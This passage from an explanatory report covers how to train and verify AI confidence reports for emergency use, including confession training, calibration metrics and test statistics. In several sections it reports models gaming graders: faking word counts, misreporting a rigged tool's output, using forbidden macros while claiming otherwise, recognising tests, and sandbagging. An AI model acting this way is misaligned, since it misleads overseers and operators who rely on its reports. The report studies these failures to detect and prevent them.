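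| Training | Accuracy | Gap | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Gap, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, with second model | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary, with probe | 63.0% | 10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

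The new reward almost removed the gap on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by one point. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the gap left by ordinary training to 21 points, which is still far too much for a crew that needs 90% confidence. The AUROC of 0.69 also means that the model became much better at stating its average accuracy than at picking out its errors.

The improvement also made replies slower. The trained model wrote out its reasons for doubt before giving a percentage, so its replies averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training. At the 100 tokens a second assumed earlier, that takes 2.5 seconds instead of 0.9. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the written doubts, replies shrank to 113 tokens, but the gap grew to 9 points on familiar questions and 26 on unfamiliar ones. A missile crew with ten seconds might accept that trade-off.

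Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger loss of accuracy when they applied the same reward to a model that solved competition maths problems. On one difficult set, the gap fell from 52 points to 22, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. Averaged over five sets, accuracy fell by only about one point, so the large drop may not be typical. Damani and colleagues' proof applies to the best possible model, whereas training moves towards that model in small steps. Ma and colleagues show that while a model is overconfident, a step that improves calibration can partly undo a step that improves accuracy.

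To fix this, they score the two parts of the reply separately. They reward the reasoning and answer for being right, and the percentage for being close to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of eight attempts at the question that were right, which depends less on luck. On the same difficult set, accuracy was 41.6% and the gap was 19 points.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, although they had labels only for final answers. They used the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution. If they had multiplied the step confidences instead, ten steps at 80% would give 11% overall without any single step looking doubtful. With the minimum, an overall confidence of 11% requires at least one step to be rated that low, which encourages the model to mark the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging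 each step, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79. An evidence display could use these step confidences to show which part of a conclusion is in doubt.

### A separate report after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a "confession" after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task loses no reward by reporting it.

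OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions without reporting it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. To work out what share of its violations it reported, we would also need to know how often it broke its instructions. If it did so in 44% of cases, it reported nine in ten violations, but if it did so in 11%, it reported only six in ten.

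Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that even when a model fools the scorer of its answers, honesty is usually the easier way to earn reward from the scorer of its confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. In its confession, the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests, which the scorer can easily confirm. If the admission convinces the scorer more than half the time, it earns more reward than a denial that works half the time.

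One of OpenAI's experiments supports the idea that truthful self-assessment can be trained. A model was trained to write sentences of set lengths and to confess when it failed. A weak model that counted words badly judged both the sentences and the confessions. The trained model learned to fool the judge by printing false word counts after its sentences, but its confessions grew more accurate until it reported nearly all of its failures.

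The argument works for admissions, which point the scorer to one thing to check. A report that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the answer itself. Almost all the violations the model failed to report came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes it had not detected. Those cases matter most to an operator. In a confession, the model might report that it skipped the Mode 1 check its instructions required, but it would probably not report that the reply it read had come from another aircraft.

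Later work found further weaknesses:

- After improved training, Barak and colleagues found that confessions more often named bad behaviour as a failure instead of expressing uncertainty about it. They became less complete on a test of deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the motive.
- Models can also confess falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B claimed four traits that nobody had trained into it, in 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each. Two Qwen models did so at most once per trait.
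- Asking about behaviour in general works badly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes tests in which models read a description of a situation and reported how they would behave. Their direct reports had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and they understated harmful behaviour.

The last result is a reason not to let a model write its own operating envelope. Operators would experience the false confessions as false alarms, which have already caused problems in hospitals.

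Training the same model to answer and to confess could also change its answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training honest reporting into add-on weights that stay off while the model answers, so that this training cannot affect the answer. Both kinds of report come after the answer, when a hurried crew may already have acted. OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a way to monitor models, and operators would probably find them more useful for reviewing the previous watch than for making immediate decisions.

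### Training for the operator's decision

None of these rewards depends on whether the model's report helps anyone. For example, squared error rewards a model for distinguishing a 70% chance from a 90% chance even when the operator should act the same way in either case.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines calibration in terms of the reader rather than the model. A model's text is calibrated if someone who has read it can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Training can apply a proper scoring rule to the reader's forecasts, so a text that leaves its main doubt until the last paragraph loses reward if the reader misses that doubt. Damani and colleagues describe a related method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that bases the reward on how confident a listener judges the speaker to be.

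To train a system for emergencies, a developer could reward it according to the quality of the operator's decision. "Missile, 64%" and "Missile. Mode 1 not checked: codes not loaded" may both be true, and this reward would favour whichever message led to better decisions. Training needs so many decisions that another model would have to stand in for the operator. That model should have an operator's limits. If it can read a page at once, the reward will not favour short messages. Restricting it to 40 words would make it more like a person with ten seconds.

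Rewarding a model only for the operator's decisions could teach it to mislead. Suppose a crew should fire only when the probability of a missile is above 90%, but actually fires above 80%. If the true probability is 85%, a false report of 60% leads the crew to the right decision, which is to hold fire. Crews would eventually discover that the figures were too low and discount them, perhaps when a real missile was approaching. It would be safer to score the percentage for accuracy and use the operator's decisions only to choose which facts to show beside it.

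Even a truthful percentage can mislead someone who combines it with their own judgement. For example, the table shows the share of patients who were having a heart attack in each of four invented groups of 100.

| Software's report | Paramedic worried | Paramedic not worried | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 60% | 65% | 55% | 60% |

The software is perfectly calibrated overall, but among patients who already worry the paramedic, the higher figure of 60% goes with a slightly lower risk, perhaps because the software and the paramedic are reacting to the same misleading sign. A paramedic who takes 60% as a reason to worry more will be wrong about these patients. Developers can correct this by recording the paramedic's first impression and calibrating the software separately for each type of impression. Recording it takes a few seconds in the ambulance, and the calibration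 requires records of what paramedics thought before they saw the screen.

### Too few emergencies to learn from

Critics can fairly ask where the training cases for an emergency system would come from. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions with known answers, but Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles in the whole 2003 war.

Developers can make many training examples by deleting information from records whose right answers they already know, as Damani and colleagues did when they deleted paragraphs. A radar developer could take recorded tracks of identified aircraft, delete the Mode 1 replies and train the classifier to report less confidence when those replies are missing. Confession training doesn't need a record of the right answers, because the scorer judges whether the report is complete and supported by evidence.

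Manufactured faults, like a written operating envelope, include only faults that someone has thought of. They also change the base rate of faults. If a third of the training inputs are faulty but only one in a thousand is faulty in service, a model that cannot tell faulty inputs from sound ones will report far too much doubt. Developers would have to correct its percentages for the real rate, which is hard to estimate.

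### Doubt as a style

A model might learn to report the right average confidence without learning which of its answers are wrong. The reward makes this likely, as the hypothetical ECG systems show. A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 100% confidence earns 0.40 on average. If it always reports 70%, like System A, it earns 0.49. If it separates its better answers from its worse ones, like System B, it earns (0.9² + 0.5²)/2, or 0.53. More than two thirds of the gain from 0.40 to 0.53 comes from getting the average confidence right.

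According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models mostly state a few confidence percentages and use the same ones for right and wrong answers, even when trained by the methods of Damani and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this clustering persists throughout training, because a model that rarely states 35% has little chance to learn when 35% is right.

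Two studies propose ways to make a model's confidence more accurate. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the confidence number a model writes out with a signal that training can adjust directly, and reports the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compared on maths and code. The other study first fine-tunes the model on examples in which wrong answers carry low confidence. It leaves out the wrong solutions themselves so that the model doesn't learn to copy them.

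Training can improve discrimination, contrary to the strongest version of the objection. Ma and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.91 on the difficult maths set, and Wu and colleagues raised it from 0.72 to 0.90 on another. Both gains were on the kind of problem the models had trained on.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Developers compete on accuracy, and honest refusals lower it. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two disagree. For GPT-5, this cut accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised the score for right answers minus wrong ones from 5 to 28. A company that advertises accuracy would leave the safeguard out. Steyvers and colleagues found that users trust longer explanations more, which adds to the pressure on developers.

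Stating the scoring in the question removed the conflict, and the safeguard then improved all four models' scores at every penalty. When errors carried no penalty, the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely say how sure they need to be. But a navy or an ambulance service can work out in advance how sure it must be before acting and write the matching penalties into its contract.

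### Whether the training carries over

In experiments so far, a model's ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right carries over to new subjects better than the accuracy of its confidence percentages. Wu and colleagues trained a model only on maths and then asked it obscure factual questions. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.70, compared with 0.56 before training. The gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 82 points to 46, a large improvement but still useless to an operator, because the model was right only 6% of the time. If the ranking holds up on a new subject, a few dozen labelled cases may be enough to correct the percentages, as after other kinds of distribution shift.

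OpenAI's confessions also worked on kinds of tests that were not in the training. GPT-5 Thinking is also much larger than the models in the calibration experiments, most of which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. But all of these tests used text. The closest any of them came to a failed sensor was a missing paragraph, which a model can notice more easily than a reply that belongs to another aircraft.

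A developer could test whether the training generalizes by leaving out whole kinds of fault. A radar model might be trained on missing codes and out-of-date tracks, then tested on replies from the wrong aircraft. If its confidence fell only on the kinds of fault it had trained on, the crew would still need equipment checks and limits set in advance for all other kinds.

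## How can a self-assessment be verified?

After training a model to report its confidence, a developer must still show a buyer that the reports are accurate. Testers usually start by comparing stated confidence with known answers, because this takes the fewest resources. They can then feed the system faulty inputs, examine the model's internal activity, run it silently alongside existing practice, test it with a crew, and keep records once it is in service.

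### Measuring calibration

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. Testers group a model's answers by stated confidence, then plot each group's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The calibration error is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

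The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. Damani and colleagues used the same squared error as a training penalty. The three hypothetical ECG systems, each right on 70 tracings out of 100, score as follows:

| System | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
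|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 70% | 0 points | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B: 90% or 50% | 0 points | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C: 99% if right, 95% if wrong | 29 points | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The calibration error does not distinguish System A from the more useful System B, but the Brier score does. System C has a perfect AUROC but the worst Brier score, because it gives 95% confidence to each of its thirty errors.

Grouping answers by confidence can also hide mistakes in the confidence figures. Suppose one group covers 90% to 100% and contains 100 answers given at 91% confidence, of which 99 are right, and 100 given at 99%, of which 91 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the measured calibration error is zero, even though the system was more confident in the less reliable answers.

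A model can score well even if its confidence doesn't depend on its answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. A predictor that used only the difficulty of each question had a calibration error of 1 point and an AUROC of 0.83, near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found for real language models. Such a predictor would give "missile" and "aircraft" the same confidence for the same radar track. Xia and colleagues therefore tested whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. Across 11 language models, most of the ten methods they tested gave stable confidence scores when only the wording changed, but struggled to distinguish answers with different meanings.

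### How an average hides danger

Suppose a system states 99% confidence in each of 10,000 cases. It is right in 99.2% of the 9,900 routine cases and 79% of the 100 unusual ones. The number of right answers is

9,900 × 0.992 + 100 × 0.79 = 9,821 + 79 = 9,900, or 99.0%.

The reliability diagram has one point, exactly on the diagonal, so the system's stated confidence matches its overall accuracy. But the system is wrong in about one in five unusual cases, and a crew that needs 90% confidence before firing should not act on its output in any of those cases.

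The usual scores barely reflect the problem. If testers separate the two groups, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 percentage points for routine cases and 20 for unusual ones, but the weighted average is only 0.4. Correcting the system to report 79% on the unusual cases would improve its Brier score only from about 0.0099 to 0.0095.

Emergencies can change the mix of cases. If half of one night's cases were unusual, the system would be right 89% of the time while still reporting 99%.

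Testers should therefore name in advance the conditions that matter, such as a patient with a pacemaker or a missing IFF reply, and publish the result for the worst of them. They also need to seek out those cases, because a random sample of 100 would contain only about one unusual case. If the system got 79 of 100 unusual cases right, testers could put its true rate on such cases between about 70% and 86%, which is enough to show that the 99% figure is false.

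### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare error

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough error-free cases to push that chance below 5%. This takes about 3/p cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 2,995 cases for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

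Only outputs above the crew's confidence threshold count towards the total. A battery that produced ten of them a day would need ten months to collect 3,000 and more than eight years to collect 30,000. A software update during that time could make the earlier cases irrelevant.

A good system can easily fail such a test. A system with an error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit, and sets the risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one in advance. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 20,000 cases to give such a system an 80% chance of passing and a system exactly at the limit a 5% chance.

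Related cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Kaur describes a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each cluster of related cases and ρ is the correlation within it. If 3,000 radar images come from 120 flights with 25 images each, and the correlation within each flight is only 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 880 independent images.

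The test cases must also resemble the cases the system handles in use. Kaur points out that a test with no errors puts no limit on the error rate in use unless testers can justify a link between the two sets of cases. The errors might all occur in a kind of case that was rare in the test but is common in use.

Simulation makes it practical to test 30,000 cases, but it too can miss conditions that occur in real use. Suppose 1% of real cases involve something the simulator leaves out, such as the unusual atmospheric conditions over the Strait of Hormuz in 1988, and the system is wrong in a tenth of those. Those errors alone would occur in 1 in 1,000 real cases, ten times the rate that 30,000 error-free simulated cases seemed to rule out. Simulation is most useful for producing rare combinations of known faults, and testers can check the simulator by replaying recorded real cases.

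Testers can also estimate the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of cases tested. If 2,000 cases have revealed six such kinds, the chance is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit on this chance that remains valid even if a developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough. With an ordinary limit, a developer who did this could stop on a lucky run. The new method can also allow for a known difference between the test cases and those in use. It limits only how often a new kind of failure will appear, and that failure could still be catastrophic.

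### Tests aimed at the limits

Testers can learn more from a small number of deliberately altered cases than from thousands of routine ones. For the ECG software, they might make these changes:

| Change | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Remove the tracing | Report that it is missing and give no reading |
| Substitute another patient's tracing | Warn that the name does not match |
| Use a kind of patient absent from development | Lower its confidence or withhold the reading |
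| Reword the request without changing its meaning | Keep the same confidence |
| Add "I need an answer now" | Keep the same confidence |
| Add that an electrode is loose | Change its confidence |

The last change matters because a system that never altered its confidence would pass the two tests before it. Testers have to run the substituted tracing through the whole device and should count how often the warning reaches the paramedic's screen.

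Testers should also insert a fixed number of faults rather than leave the number to chance. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models' tools failed at random, at rates as low as 1 in 10,000. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 sets of trials contained a failure. The models had no failures to respond to, which on a chart looked as if the behaviour under study had disappeared. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a set of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures.

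Wording can change a model's stated confidence without any new evidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), short remarks conveying the user's attitude raised the stated confidence of three small models and weakened its link to their internal probabilities. Telling the models to report those probabilities made no significant difference. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a model gave the same reasoning higher confidence, on average, when other context surrounded it.

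Asking a model for a confidence figure can change how it behaves. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), asking for confidence scores made older models easier to argue out of their answers in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Testers should therefore keep the confidence display on, as it would be in service, when they test how a model responds to user pressure.

A model's stated confidence can be consistent and still be badly wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small models stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and that asking in a different way changed the gap by less than 10 points for four of the five models. The most useful result for a crew is how often pressure moves the stated confidence across the threshold for acting. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a rise from 88% to 92% could lead them to fire.

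### Checking a report against internal activity

These tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can miss the kind of dormant fault that Shakhovska and colleagues describe. Models' written reasoning may also reveal less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

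Researchers can translate some of a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two modified copies of the model. One copy receives the list of numbers that the model computes at a given token and describes it in text. The other copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits important content scores badly.

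In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to compute a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Despite instructions to report results accurately, the model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and relied on that figure, and a separate method for tracing influences within the model supported this. Although the sum was right, the model misreported the tool's output. A model could misreport an IFF reply in the same way.

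In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shorthand, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the work, but nothing in the model's written output did.

The descriptions contain many false details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific source that the text did not mention. Themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. An investigator might therefore give some weight to repeated signs that a model relied on memory instead of using a tool, but very little to a particular transponder code in a description.

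A tester could also look for components that inflate the model's confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified such components in a model with 3 billion parameters. When the researchers asked the model for its confidence in three other ways, six to eight of the ten strongest components were the same each time.

According to Lindsey, tools that translate activity into text now inform Anthropic's production monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In an emergency system, a suspicious description could be a reason to withdraw an output or investigate it later, but a clean one should not replace a check that the IFF codes are loaded.

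### When a model may misreport its ability

A general-purpose model may have learned that misrepresenting its ability gets a better result. It could overstate its reliability to pass an acceptance test, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The greatest danger for a crew is a model that reports its uncertainty carefully when its inputs look like a test but carelessly in service, because no measurement made before deployment would then reflect how it behaves in use.

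Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised some safety tests as tests, even without mentioning this in its written reasoning. The signs were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Testers can make this recognition less likely by inserting faults into recorded traffic that looks like ordinary service.

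Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is still difficult to detect. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* summarises research in which training models to report their own errors also made them more likely to admit hidden objectives. But it describes lie detection as hard, and reports that while researchers could detect sabotaged code, sandbagging "remains elusive".

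A clean result from a sandbagging test means little unless testers know how often the test flags both dishonest and honest models. Kaur recommends trying the test first on a model known to have the ability being tested. Suppose a test catches 90% of models that developers have trained to underperform and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. A clean result then divides the odds of sandbagging by nine, so a 20% probability falls to about 3%. If the test wrongly flags 85% of honest models, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 14%. The calculation assumes that the model under test is no better at hiding its abilities than the models used to measure the test's accuracy.

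### Silent running and trials with crews

Before a crew sees any reports from a system, developers can run it on live cases with the output hidden. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this silent deployment. Developers can then compare each report with the true outcome, which the report cannot have affected because nobody acted on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also recording delays, missing data and how often cases involve patients the system was not built for.

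*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at a children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions in six months. The run was long enough to track the model's performance month by month, but too short to measure rare errors. Even if all 1,052 predictions had been correct, they would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 350.

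A Patriot battery could collect evidence about its false alarm rate much faster. A crew that needs a "missile" label to be right 90% of the time could have accepted only one false alarm in the 41,000 friendly sorties of 2003. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the battery would have to watch about 123,000 independent flights without a false alarm. It could watch them in peacetime near busy airspace, with its launchers disconnected.

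However, airliners with working transponders are easier to recognise than a Tornado whose IFF has failed, so testers would need to repeat the exercise with the transponder replies removed. Silent running would also show very little about missiles. Even if Patriot had recognised all nine that it faced in 2003, that would show only that its miss rate was below 28%.

A silent run cannot show how people will use the reports. *AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should judge medical AI by its effect on patients, and places silent trials before randomised ones. For missile crews, the simulator experiment proposed earlier is the equivalent of a randomised trial.

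How people prepare these trials matters too. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that organisations should qualify the whole workflow, because the same AI tool can improve or degrade safety analysis depending on how engineers use it. An engineer who starts from an AI-generated list of hazards may spend most of the time checking that list and overlook what it leaves out. The argument is theoretical, but it takes little effort for testers to write their own list of faults before they look at one from an AI system.

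### Records after deployment

Once a system is in service, its records should include each input as the system received it, the state of the equipment, the confidence the system reported, what the screen showed and when, what the operator did, and what turned out to be true. After the Gettysburg shootdown, such a log would have shown whether the consoles had displayed a fault message.

Developers can use these records to recalibrate the confidence that the system displays. If 320 of 400 outputs shown with 90% confidence were right, the display should show 80% for such outputs. But a successful warning can look like a false alarm. When a sepsis alert leads to early treatment, the patient may never become seriously ill, and recalibrating on that record would lower the confidence shown for similar alerts, even though this one worked. Reviewers can limit this error by judging the alert on evidence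 from before the treatment, such as a blood sample.

Gradual decline also shows up slowly in records. Suppose 300 high-confidence outputs a month normally include three errors. A month with six could mean the error rate has doubled, but even at the normal rate, six or more would occur by chance in about 8% of months. Missing readings and unfamiliar inputs can give an earlier warning, because staff can count them without waiting for outcomes.

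Hospitals have no standard way to test and monitor AI models. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials vary widely and lack formal guidance, and that there is little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in routine practice.

### Who should test, and when a crew may rely on the result

A developer has an interest in a good result, so someone else should choose the hidden test cases and decide whether the test supports the claim. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test cases under controlled access, and names METR, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute among those already building the capacity for independent evaluation. Army evaluators could run the trials with missile crews, as they did with Patriot's new software in 2006, and a hospital could run its own silent trial.

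Examining a model's internal activity requires the developer's cooperation. For buyers without this access, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits at the developer's premises or agreements with outside evaluators. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Those evaluators will verify safety practices in general, so a navy or ambulance service would still have to arrange a test of its own system.

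The evidence needed depends on the decision. A paramedic who would act on a 20% chance that an alarm is right needs fairly little. Ten correct alarms out of 20 independent ones from the local ambulance service would show with 95% confidence that the alarms are right more than 30% of the time. A missile crew cannot call a missile back, so it needs the long record on friendly aircraft, separate tests of whether the system recognises missiles, and results for each named fault.

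In both cases, the warnings must reach the screen when testers insert faults, and operators working under real deadlines must make fewer harmful errors with the report than without it. Permission to rely on the report should cover only the conditions and software version tested. A named person outside the crew should have authority to withdraw that permission when the records show a change, because a crew with one minute to decide cannot review the evidence.
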